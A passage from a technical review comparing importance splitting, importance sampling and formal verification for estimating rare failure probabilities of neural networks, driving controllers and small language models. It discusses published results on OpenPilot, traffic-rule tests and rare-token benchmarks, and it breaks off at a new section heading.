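Fixing units clearly scales better to images, but the 95% threshold is far from the rare failure probabilities for which people use splitting. If a network hardly ever fails, 180 random draws without a failure are enough to show, with 99.99% confidence, that it fails less than 5% of the time. The theory guarantees exact bounds, but the certificates in this experiment were statistical because Wang and Tsiotras found the exact calculation too slow and estimated each branch's probability from 100,000 random draws. They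 also cut the normal noise down to its central 99.7%. That is harmless at a threshold of 95%, but a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ could lie entirely in the 0.3% left out.

### Proofs combined with samples

Marzari and colleagues tighten a verifier's bounds by replacing the provable range of each hidden unit with a range estimated from random inputs. The narrower ranges let them certify noise up to 3.6 times larger than worst-case methods could, with at least 99% confidence, and gave answers on competition problems that formal tools had failed to solve. They use extreme value theory to estimate the true extremes from the sampled ones, but the two can be far apart when there are many inputs. In the 784-pixel sum, the largest of 100,000 random draws would typically reach only about 9% of the maximum.

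Blohm and colleagues draw random inputs from the data distribution and check robustness around each one, with either a verifier or an attack. If no confident prediction in the sample is fragile, then inputs with fragile, confident predictions are rare with high probability. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, though the time each check takes does. By their formula, about 6,800 checks are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that such predictions occur on less than 1% of inputs. Showing that they occur on less than one in a million takes about 120 million checks, so the approach is no better than plain Monte Carlo for rare cases.

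An older paper, *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), proposes using a verifier's bounds to find a region that contains every failure, then estimating the failure probability by importance sampling inside it. The rest of the input space would need no samples. The paper reports no experiments. Splitting could replace importance sampling, and the bounds would still guarantee that no failure lay outside the region.

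### Which question needs which tool

The case for verification is strongest for small networks with a known operating region. ERAN settled 219 of the 225 aircraft cases, and for those an estimate is a poor substitute for a proof. A proof holds for every input distribution on the region, whereas an estimate of 10⁻¹² under independent noise may not hold under correlated noise. A proof also holds when an opponent picks the input, and after any number of uses. It doesn't depend on how well particles move, which probably matters more than it seems, given that ten repeated runs failed to expose the nine wrong certificates. Certified training can extend verification to somewhat larger networks by making them easier to prove safe.

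Formal verification is less useful when the property is false. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly misread some input, so a verifier would at best confirm what the manufacturer already knows. It is more useful to know how often the network fails. Under normally distributed noise, any image can occur, so a classifier that gives more than one answer will practically always have a positive failure probability, and only its size is of interest.

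For a network of moderate size, it makes sense to start with a gradient attack, which takes little compute and shows that a failure exists if it succeeds. If it fails, a verifier may be able to prove that no failures exist. Splitting is worth running when the attack has succeeded and the tester wants to know how often random inputs would cause a failure, or when the verifier times out.

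## When is splitting better than importance sampling, and when worse?

Importance sampling, which draws samples from a proposal distribution and reweights them to correct the estimate, is the main alternative to splitting when a verifier times out. It can need hundreds of times fewer network runs than splitting or give a badly wrong answer, depending mostly on how much the tester knows about where the failures lie.

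### Weights in many dimensions

Take the noisy digit, with each pixel's noise divided by σ, so that the input is a list of 784 standard normal numbers. Suppose a tester who doesn't know where the failures lie simply makes the noise stronger, with standard deviation s instead of 1. As with the 1,500 variables of the simulated earthquake, the weight is a product of one ratio per input and averages 1. The average squared weight of a single pixel is

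s² / √(2s² − 1)

For s = 1.1 this is 1.0154, and the average for the whole input is this number raised to the power of the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Average squared weight at s = 1.1 | Samples to estimate the average weight to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (aircraft network) | 1.08 | 8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 360 |
| 784 (digit) | 1.6 × 10⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 3,072 (small colour photograph) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²² |

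The proposal almost never produces images like those from the original distribution. The squared length of the noise averages 949 under the proposal and 784 under the original, and only about one proposed image in 7,000 has noise as short as that of a typical original image. The result is weight degeneracy, in which those few images carry nearly all the weight and a typical proposed image has a weight of about 0.0005.

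Splitting avoids such weights but pays instead with moves that it must make one after another and with samples that resemble their ancestors.

### When the most likely failure is known

Importance sampling looks far more efficient than splitting if the tester knows where the failures are. Suppose that the margin is a weighted sum of the pixels and that failure lies 4.75 standard deviations out, so p is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal keeps the original noise but centres it on the nearest failing image. This shift is along one direction, so the other 783 do not affect the weights. About half of the samples fail, and about 540 samples give a relative error of 10%, whatever the number of pixels. The last-particle algorithm needed about 380,000 runs for the same error, with 20 moves per replacement.

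The 540 samples are also independent, so a tester can run them all at once on separate machines, stop at any time and compute an error bar from the same samples. A splitting run with six levels and 1,000 moves per level has to make 5,000 network passes in sequence, however many processors are available. The importance sampling estimate is also unbiased for any sample size if the proposal covers every failure.

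This efficiency depends on placing the centre accurately. If the centre is off by 0.1 standard deviations on every pixel, at right angles to the true direction, the average squared weight rises by a factor of e^(784 × 0.01), or about 2,500, and the 540 samples become about 1.6 million. A tester who located the centre by averaging 100 independent failing images would make errors of this size. Keeping the increase small takes about as many failing images as the network has inputs, and these are hard to collect when failures are rare. A gradient attack can find the centre directly, which is an idea behind Tit and Furon's 2024 estimator.

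### Dominating points

A single shifted centre is not enough when the failure region is bent or comes in several pieces. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, handle such regions with a set of dominating points. For standard normal inputs, the search works as follows:

1. Find the failing input closest to the origin, which is the most probable failure.
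2. Draw the flat surface through it, at right angles to the line from the origin.
3. If some failing inputs lie on the near side of every surface drawn so far, find the closest of these and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The proposal is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point. The surfaces matter because samples beyond them have bounded weights. With one point at distance 4.75, a sample beyond the surface has a weight of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the weight of a failing sample on the near side grows exponentially with its distance from the surface. With r points, the bound is at most r times higher.

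Finding the closest failure of a ReLU network is an optimisation problem with a binary variable for each unit that can be either on or off. Such problems are NP-hard in general. The first search also determines whether the network can fail at all, so the method needs the same exact reasoning as a verifier and has the same limits on network size.

Bai and colleagues prove that, when the search succeeds, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises, for piecewise linear networks and normal inputs. With plain Monte Carlo, it grows exponentially. They tested the method on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units that classifies telescope images from 10 measurements. The network had 217 dominating points around a single test input, and a random forest trained on the same data had 53. With 50,000 samples, the confidence intervals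 were tight at every noise level they tried.

The digit network has hidden layers of the same size but 784 inputs, so it may well have many more points. Some failure regions have no finite set of such points. For instance, in the earthquake example where failure meant that the sum of squares exceeded 1,500, every boundary point lies on the near side of every other boundary point's surface.

### What happens when a point is missing

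Leaving out a distant point does little harm, because a second failure region at distance 5.5 would add only about 2% to a probability that comes mainly from a region at 4.75. The larger risk is missing a point that contributes about as much to the probability as the ones the tester found.

Suppose a single normal input fails if it is above 4.75 or below −4.75, and the tester centres the proposal on 4.75. The true failure probability is 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. A draw from the proposal lands below −4.75 about once in 10²¹ tries, and its weight is then at least 5 × 10¹⁴. The estimator is unbiased, but almost every run gives about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a misleadingly small error bar.

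*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result and warns that methods for black-box systems can fail in the same way. One such method is the cross-entropy method, which adjusts a proposal step by step towards failure. In a test with two inputs and two dominating points, at probabilities of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ and below, its final proposal was centred on only one of the points. Its estimates were 50% too low, yet its reported relative error was below 1% on the less rare cases.

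Splitting can also underestimate the failure probability. Arief and colleagues tested a failure region made of two circles, one centred at (0, 5) with radius 1 and the other at (5, 0) with radius 0.5. Their score uses the full distance to the large circle but divides the distance to the small one by 100. The score therefore rises towards the small circle almost everywhere, and the large circle has little effect on it until a particle is next to that circle. Both splitting and the cross-entropy method gave estimates far below the truth. With standard normal inputs, the large circle holds about 94% of the failure probability, so a run that missed it would give an estimate about one-sixteenth of the true value.

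Splitting would work in this example with a different score, the plain distance to the nearest circle, which treats both circles alike. A tester with a real network doesn't know which scores will make splitting fail this way. But splitting starts from the whole input distribution and can discover failure regions that weren't specified in advance, while a fixed proposal finds only the regions its designer built into it.

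### A certified upper bound

Arief and colleagues address undetected underestimation with Deep-PrAE, which estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Its one assumption about the system is orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, so does any input at least as extreme in every coordinate. The whole box between a safe sample and the origin is therefore also safe.

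The first stage draws samples from a broad distribution, labels each as safe or failing, and trains a small neural network to tell them apart. It then moves the classifier's threshold until every point classified as safe lies inside the boxes proved safe, so the remaining region must contain every failure. The second stage finds the dominating points of this region and runs importance sampling on it. Because the region may also include safe points, the probability being estimated is at or above the true failure probability.

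In the two-input test, Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value, and the relative error of the upper bound was about 3%. In a second test, a simulated car followed another whose driver changed acceleration randomly 15 times. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking a crash rate of 10⁻⁸ in this test would take about 1,000 simulations, or 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

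The certificate depends on the monotonicity assumption, which is reasonable for a lead car that brakes harder and harder. It is much less plausible for pixels, where changing an image further can make a misclassified digit correctly classified again. Even if the assumption held, the safe boxes would be useless for images. If the first stage draws uniformly from a box in 784 dimensions, the chance that one random point lies inside another's safe box is 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴, so even 10,000 safe samples would prove almost nothing safe. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, develop the theory further, still focusing on bounds.

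### Splitting as a series of small reweightings

Splitting and importance sampling are more closely related than these comparisons suggest. Both belong to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that carry a population of samples through a sequence of distributions by reweighting, copying and moving them. Kinnear and DiazDelaO write each distribution as η(x)/P, where the program can compute η(x) and P is an unknown constant. The ratio of each P to the previous one is the average of η_new(x)/η_old(x) over samples from the previous distribution. Multiplying these ratios gives the failure probability.

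In subset simulation, η is the input density above the current level and zero below it. Each level serves as a proposal for the next. The density cancels in the ratio of successive η's, so a particle has weight 1 if it passes the next level and 0 if it doesn't, and the average weight is the fraction that pass. At p₀ = 0.1, dividing by this average gives survivors a weight of 10, for any number of inputs. At p = 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo amounts to a single step in which survivors have a weight of one million. Splitting replaces it with six steps in which they have a weight of 10.

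Soft levels make the reweighting gradual. The density cancels here too, so the ratio depends only on the score, and it never exceeds 2. In their experiments, Kinnear and DiazDelaO set the target standard deviation of the weights to 1.5 times their mean, about what a hard level with probability 0.31 would give. Bridge sampling, which researchers have applied to driving simulators, refines the same scheme by estimating each ratio from samples on both sides of the step.

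The cross-entropy method follows the same sequence but replaces each distribution with a fitted density that it can sample directly. It needs no Markov chain, so its samples are independent. But the fitted density no longer cancels against the input density, so the weights can degenerate again.

### Hybrids on engineering benchmarks

Recent hybrids try to combine the gradual approach of splitting with independent samples. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) uses several normal proposals. Each round draws samples from all of them, raises the level as subset simulation does, assigns each sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it, and refits the proposals. To limit degeneracy, the algorithm flattens the weights when too few samples have most of the weight, and pulls each proposal's covariance matrix towards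 a simpler shape.

They tested it on three problems with two inputs and several failure regions. With six proposals and 200 samples from each per round, the relative error was about 3% for a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻³ and about 4% for 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. A cross-entropy method with several proposals had errors of 37% and 180% on the same two problems. On the third problem, where the failure probability was 7%, five rounds of 30 proposals (30,000 samples) gave an error of about 3.5%. Plain Monte Carlo would do better with the same number of samples.

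The fourth problem had a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs and a true probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ whatever their number. The table gives the average estimate, with the spread between runs in brackets:

| Inputs | Helal and Elvira's hybrid | Rival cross-entropy method | Subset simulation with a normal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.30 × 10⁻⁴ (2.0%) | 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ (46%) | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ (14%) |
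| 40 | 2.32 × 10⁻⁴ (2.9%) | 2.41 × 10⁻⁴ (50%) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (24%) |
| 60 | 2.29 × 10⁻⁴ (4.6%) | 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ (54%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ (31%) |
| 80 | 2.13 × 10⁻⁴ (6.5%) | 4.83 × 10⁻⁴ (62%) | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² (50%) |

The last column isn't evidence against ordinary splitting, because that version replaces the Markov chain with a single normal proposal at each level. The hybrid used 105,000 to 135,000 evaluations of the score. With that many, standard subset simulation would have an error of roughly 5% to 6% on this problem regardless of the number of inputs, if its correlation factor were between 1.6 and 4.4. The hybrid is therefore more accurate up to about 60 inputs and has probably lost its advantage by 80. A proposal shifted to the known failure point would have an error of 0.6%.

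Kinnear and DiazDelaO's niching importance sampling uses splitting only to find the failure regions, which they call niches. It starts single chains from random inputs and moves each one towards failure. To keep new chains out of regions it has already found, it computes the score halfway between two points. If the midpoint scores lower than both, it treats them as belonging to separate niches. It then runs a chain inside each region, fits a mixture distribution to the failing samples and finishes with importance sampling.

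They ran it 100 times on each of five problems, against splitting with soft levels and an improved cross-entropy method. These are the results with about 100 inputs, again with the spread between runs in brackets:

| Problem | True probability | Soft levels | Cross-entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear function | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ (231%) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (24%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (10%) |
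| "Meatball" function with four failure regions | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ (406%) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ (995%) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (11%) |
| Two masses on springs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ (310%) | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ (6%) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (12%) |
| Vehicle suspension | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 in every run | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ (382%) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (10%) |
| Losses on a loan portfolio | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ (22%) | 1.8 × 10⁻³ (6%) | 1.8 × 10⁻³ (12%) |

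Niching used 9,000 to 19,000 evaluations per run, about as many as soft levels. The cross-entropy result for the springs is the most worrying in the table because it is a third of the true value, yet the runs agree to within 6%, so repeating the test would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. Estimates from soft levels vary much more between runs on the first four problems, so the tester can at least see that they are unreliable, except on the suspension, where all 100 runs returned zero.

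Kinnear and DiazDelaO chose the first four problems because they mislead methods that climb towards failure, so the table is little evidence of how often a real network would mislead such methods. These problems are also easier than their number of inputs suggests. Each originally had two or three variables, and the larger versions replace each variable with a scaled sum of many inputs, so failure still depends on only two or three directions.

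Niching needs more evaluations as inputs are added. Its rule for lengthening the chains allots 30 evaluations per input for each important region, or 23,500 for a digit and 4.5 million for an ImageNet photograph. By default, it stops looking after about ten initial failures. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that the estimate will almost certainly be too low if there are more important regions than that.

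### Choosing between them

The choice between splitting and importance sampling depends on what the tester knows about the failures and on the hardware. The table assumes numerical inputs with a known density and a failure probability too small for plain Monte Carlo. Text lacks the geometry of numerical inputs, and researchers have compared the two methods on it in separate tests for next-token events and for generated responses.

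| Condition | Importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 inputs | Usually better, since fitting a proposal takes few samples | Works, but needs more evaluations |
| Thousands of inputs | Only if the proposal changes a few well-chosen directions | Better, if the moves mix well |
| Most likely failure points known | Much better, with hundreds of samples instead of hundreds of thousands | Makes no use of the knowledge |
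| Gradients available | An attack can supply the centre of the proposal | Gradient-based moves help when the region above a level is narrow or curved |
| No gradients and no known failures | Has to learn its proposal from samples, and may settle on one region | Better, since it needs only a score |
| Many processors | All samples run at once, after the search for a proposal | Levels and moves run in sequence |
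| Several failure modes, all known | Better, with one proposal component for each | Can lose a mode by chance if the population is small |
| Several failure modes, some unknown | Misses them, with a small reported error | Finds those towards which the score rises early |

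## Can splitting estimate crash rates of vehicles and controllers?

We can apply splitting to a simulated drive much as we do to a noisy image of a digit. A learned driving policy or another controller runs in a simulator where traffic, weather and sensor errors vary randomly, and failure is an event such as a collision within ten seconds. The main practical difference is running time. A small network can process millions of images in a minute, but one simulated drive can take a minute, so 100,000 drives would take one machine about 69 days.

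Real crash rates are also very low. Arief and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which fits fatal crashes, since minor ones are far more common. A ten-second run at 20 metres per second covers an eighth of a mile, so a car that matched this rate would have such a crash in about one run in 500 million. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 50 billion runs to estimate that probability to within 10%.

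### Changing a whole drive or copying it midway

A tester can treat all the random draws of a run as one long input and use a kernel to change it, as Au and Beck did with earthquakes. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) does this with OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, in the open-source simulator CARLA. The input has 426 numbers. Four set the weather, 18 set the starting positions and speeds of six cars, and 404 are weights in the network that drives the five cars around OpenPilot. After each change to the input, the simulator runs the drive again from the start.

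This works only if the same 426 numbers always produce the same drive. OpenPilot's components exchange messages without a fixed order, so two runs on the same input could differ. Norden and colleagues made the control software run in a fixed sequence and replaced its real-time clock with the simulator's.

The restart version saves a drive when it crosses a danger level and continues it several times. This would not help in the OpenPilot test, where all the randomness is set before the cars start moving, so every copy would repeat the original. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) could use restarts because its randomness comes from the sensors during the drive. Every tenth of a second, a statistical model trained on 65,500 recorded results from a laser-based obstacle detector randomly sets whether the car fails to detect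 an obstacle and how far off its position estimate is. Each restart must also restore the state of the car's own software, which tracks other vehicles over time and would behave differently with an empty memory.

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) models lane changes in which a car takes a random time to react to another car's manoeuvre. If copies of a simulation inherited a reaction time drawn in advance, they would all react at the same moment. The simulator therefore uses a countdown that starts from an exponential random number and runs faster when a reaction is more likely, and it draws a new number at every restart. Redrawing is valid because exponential variables are memoryless. Zaker and colleagues also copy survivors as evenly as possible, so that none drops out by chance. With 1,000 particles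 and 300 survivors, each survivor gets three copies, and 100 chosen at random get a fourth.

Neither version needs a differentiable simulator unless the tester wants gradient-based moves. A restart requires simulating only the rest of a drive, whereas each kernel move requires simulating a whole drive. However, only kernel moves can change conditions fixed at the start of the drive, such as the weather.

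### Scores for driving

Norden and colleagues scored each drive by its minimum time to collision:

f(X) = min over t of (min over i of Tᵢ(t))

Tᵢ(t) is the time until the test car and car i would touch if both kept the velocities they had at time t. The score is −f(X), and failure means that f(X) is below 0.1 seconds, so the estimate includes some very near misses.

Time to collision assumes constant velocity, which is a strong assumption. If two cars drive 10 metres apart at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite, the same as on an empty road. If the car in front then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, they collide 1.6 seconds later unless the second car reacts. A car that cuts sharply into the next lane can briefly have a very short time to collision even if it is about to straighten out. Splitting could therefore keep harmless cut-ins and discard tailgating drives.

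Innes and Ramamoorthy wrote traffic rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. Each rule has a robustness, which is positive if a drive obeys the rule and negative if the drive breaks it. For "always keep a safe distance", the robustness is the smallest value over time of the gap minus the safe distance. If that difference is 6, then 2, then 9 metres, the robustness is 2. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest value over time, and for "and", it is the smaller of the two values being combined. Negating the robustness gives a score that reaches zero when the drive breaks the rule.

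Both scores depend on a drive's worst moment and don't account for how much time remains. A car that first comes within 2 metres of another with three seconds left is much more likely to crash than one that first gets that close with a tenth of a second left, but a restart run copies both equally. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) covers scores for models that include timers, where importance sampling is especially hard to automate.

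Scoring a drive by its worst moment also creates ties, because two copies of the same drive get identical scores if neither has a worse moment after the restart. When all the particles tie, none survive to be copied, which Innes and Ramamoorthy call an extinction. On the rule whose violations were rarest, this happened too often when they discarded either very few or very many particles per round.

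### Four traffic rules

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a four-second lane change in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle while two other cars merge. They used 250 particles and discarded 25 per round. For comparison, they made 250 plain Monte Carlo runs and trained a neural proposal with the cross-entropy method over ten stages of 250 runs. The reference values come from 100,000 plain runs:

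| Rule | Reference | Splitting (spread between repetitions) | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ (6.2 × 10⁻³) | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (2.1 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ (3.4 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (1.8 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 0 |

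Splitting was clearly better than the learned proposal, which concentrated on a few very unlikely failures. The comparison with plain Monte Carlo is less fair because the computing effort was not equal, and Innes and Ramamoorthy leave an equal-effort comparison to future work. Reaching a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻³ by discarding a tenth of the particles at a time takes about 45 rounds, or 1,100 restarts. If each restart takes half a drive on average, the total is about 800 full drives. Plain Monte Carlo would have a relative error of 37% with that many drives, compared with 68% for splitting. The same calculation favours plain Monte Carlo on the next two rules. The ideal error for 250 particles on the first rule is only 14%, so the score was probably a poor guide.

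On the rarest rule, the average estimate was seven times the reference value. The reference value is based on only about five failures, which gives it an error of roughly 45%, too small to explain the difference. The reported standard deviation looks like a misprint, because five non-negative estimates with that average can't have a standard deviation above 7.8 × 10⁻⁴.

### OpenPilot in the simulator

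Norden and colleagues ran splitting seven times with 450 particles. OpenPilot failed in about one drive in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles. For events rarer than about one in 1,000, splitting had lower variance than plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs, and at the failure threshold its variance was up to ten times lower. Plain Monte Carlo was better for more common events.

Their headline saving of two orders of magnitude comes from training a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found, then using it as the proposal for importance sampling. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that can generate samples and compute their densities. The flow can miss any failure mode that splitting missed, and the reference estimate is too imprecise to rule this out. Its 160,000 plain runs contain about 16 failures, which gives a relative error of 25%, so the comparison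 might not reveal a missing mode that accounts for a third of the failures.

The failing drives fell into four clusters, combining glare or heavy rain with low or high relative speeds. In one drive, low sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planner relied on the average estimate, which had shifted forwards, and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure. Real OpenPilot cars usually have radar, which CARLA could not simulate, so they might avoid some of these crashes.

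### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) combined soft levels with Hamiltonian moves. At each stage, the method multiplies the input density by exp(−βd), where d is a run's distance from failure, which is zero once the run fails, and β rises from zero over the stages.

Bridge sampling estimates each stage's factor from the old population and the new one. If β rises by Δ, the estimate is

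(average of exp(−Δd/2) over the old population) / (average of exp(Δd/2) over the new population)

This is accurate when the two populations overlap. Sinha and colleagues increase the overlap by training a normalizing flow at each stage that maps the population to approximately a standard normal distribution, which also makes it easier for the kernel to move.

They gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls and repeated each test ten times. The table converts their mean squared errors into relative errors:

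| Test | Inputs | True probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing, AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
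| Racing, WorldModelRacer | 24 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well on the rockets, whose 100 inputs describe wind gusts during a landing, but it didn't help on MountainCar, which has two inputs. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Earlier researchers had formally proved that the network controlling it always succeeds if the car starts from rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting velocity, and the network then failed about 16 times in a million. The failures lie in a thin, strongly curved region where particles move poorly. Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on this task, but with only ten repetitions, the difference could be due to chance.

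Neural bridge sampling's advantage over splitting on the rockets is also smaller than it looks, because Sinha and colleagues count a simulation and its gradient as one call. If splitting had two or three times the budget to make up for the gradients, it would roughly match neural bridge sampling on both rockets. This objection is weaker for the racing game. Its simulator provides no gradients, so they fitted a statistical model to past runs and took gradients from that model, which takes little time compared with a simulation lasting up to a minute.

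The racing test also shows why failure probabilities matter when choosing between controllers. The two agents had nearly the same average reward, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer had a disastrous race about 2.6 times as often.

### Levels from logical formulas

Model checkers explore all the states of a formal model and compute the probability of an event directly. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), this works however rare the event is, but a large number of states is an obstacle. Statistical model checking simulates the model instead, and needs splitting or importance sampling when the event is rare.

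In *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel (2013) builds the levels from the formula that defines the event. If the event is "a and b and c", the levels can be "a", then "a and b", then all three. Adding the parts in any order gives a valid product, but a formula with few parts gives few levels. Jegourel therefore adds information such as the length of a run to make the score finer.

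The test modelled the dining philosophers problem, in which neighbouring diners share forks, with 150 diners and more than 2¹⁴⁴ states. The event was one particular diner eating within 30 steps. With a level probability of about 0.85, the algorithm needed about 96 rounds, which implies an event probability near 2 × 10⁻⁷. It was 800 to 5,000 times faster than plain Monte Carlo. Restarting from any state is easy in a formal model like this one but much harder in a full driving system.

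### Vehicle tests in 2025 and 2026

Aviation researchers applied the method earlier, for example in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016), which concerns light drones that lack equipment for detecting other aircraft. More recently, splitting has become part of a public driving benchmark. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the lane-change model of Zaker and colleagues, in which two automated cars move into the same gap from opposite sides. One of them can break off only if it notices the other, which requires elliptical "awareness zones" around the two cars to overlap.

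When the zones were 1.6275 times the size of the ellipses that define a collision, splitting gave a collision probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ and plain Monte Carlo gave 7.9 × 10⁻⁵. At 1.7375 times, splitting gave 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ and plain Monte Carlo gave zero. The zero can't confirm splitting's estimate, though Abate and colleagues take this result as a sign of splitting's precision.

*Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) compared subset simulation with a method that combines estimates from the full model and from simplified models, which have fewer variables or longer time steps. Subset simulation did worse. This is weak evidence about adaptive subset simulation, because the problem had only five variables and the researchers fixed the levels by hand.

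*From Research to Practice* (2026) recommends subset simulation for estimating how often a black-box driving system fails in rare but realistic traffic, using a scenario distribution learned from real data. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already used similar methods, and that the main limitation was the large number of scenario variables. The rocket and OpenPilot results suggest that the sampler can work with a hundred or more inputs, though specifying a realistic distribution over that many may be harder.

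### Which traffic does the rate describe?

A simulated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulator and its traffic model. In the lane-change benchmark, the two awareness zones differ by only 35 centimetres in forward reach, but their collision probabilities differ by a factor of about 160. A small error in that setting would affect the estimated crash rate far more than any sampling error in the table.

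The OpenPilot test contains debatable choices of this kind. By the formulas Norden and colleagues give, heavy rain falls in 42% of the drives, and rain was one of the two main conditions behind the failures. All five surrounding cars share network weights within a drive, so no drive has one reckless driver among four careful ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy go further and fix the traffic completely, so the other cars never react to the test car.

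Norden and colleagues accept that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic simulator, and write that real-world tests should confirm the evidence from simulation. But they argue that the search still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even when the traffic model is wrong. Sinha and colleagues also warn of overconfidence, and suggest computing the highest failure probability over a set of plausible input distributions.

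The reply is convincing for finding faults, since the glare crash revealed a weakness in OpenPilot's planner regardless of the weather statistics. But it does not justify the figure of one failure per 1,250 miles. A tester can partly correct such a figure by reweighting the failing drives. If 60% of them were rainy and rain really fell in 10% of drives instead of 42%, the failure rate would drop by about a quarter. This works for a few weather variables, but it would be much harder for the 404 weights that govern the other drivers, because importance weights over that many inputs degenerate and nobody knows the correct distribution.

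## Can splitting handle text as input?

Most inputs in the earlier tests were lists of numbers, which a kernel can change slightly. Text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a kernel cannot change a token by a small amount.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark that uses random texts of 21 to 34 tokens as input. The task is to estimate how often a small language model ranks a given target token first as the next one.

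The benchmark has eight input distributions, each of which picks its random tokens independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another English words, and another Python tokens ending in a colon. The three models have 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² texts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to get reference probabilities. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except for hexadecimal text, where only 159 tokens qualified on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one. Each estimator is limited to roughly 65,000 model runs per token, so plain Monte Carlo would nearly always return zero.

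### Moving from one text to another

A simple valid kernel for such texts picks a position, draws a new token from that position's distribution, runs the model, and keeps the change if the target's margin is still at or above the level. Since the tokens are independent, every candidate passes the first test, as with the conditional sampler for pixels.

With text, the smallest possible change replaces a whole token, and a single token can decide the margin. When too few candidates pass, there is no step size to reduce. Back-propagation still gives a gradient, but it describes an infinitesimal change to a token's encoding, which no real token provides, so it can only roughly predict which replacements would help. Ties are less of a problem, because the margin is the difference between two logits, the raw numbers that a model gives to each possible next token. A coarser score, such as the target's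 rank, would produce many ties.

Isolated triggers are harder to handle. Wu and Hilton mention a model that gives the target a high logit only when the last two tokens are the same. If a level requires such a match, a kernel that replaces one token at a time can't turn a text ending in "cat cat" into one ending in "dog dog", because the text in between falls below the level. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the matching texts form 1,000 separate islands, and each particle stays on its own island. If only ten of the islands lead to failure, a run with 100 survivors at that level has a 37% chance of missing all ten. Replacing both tokens at once would connect the islands, but only one such candidate in 1,000 would match.

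### Counting the solutions of a puzzle

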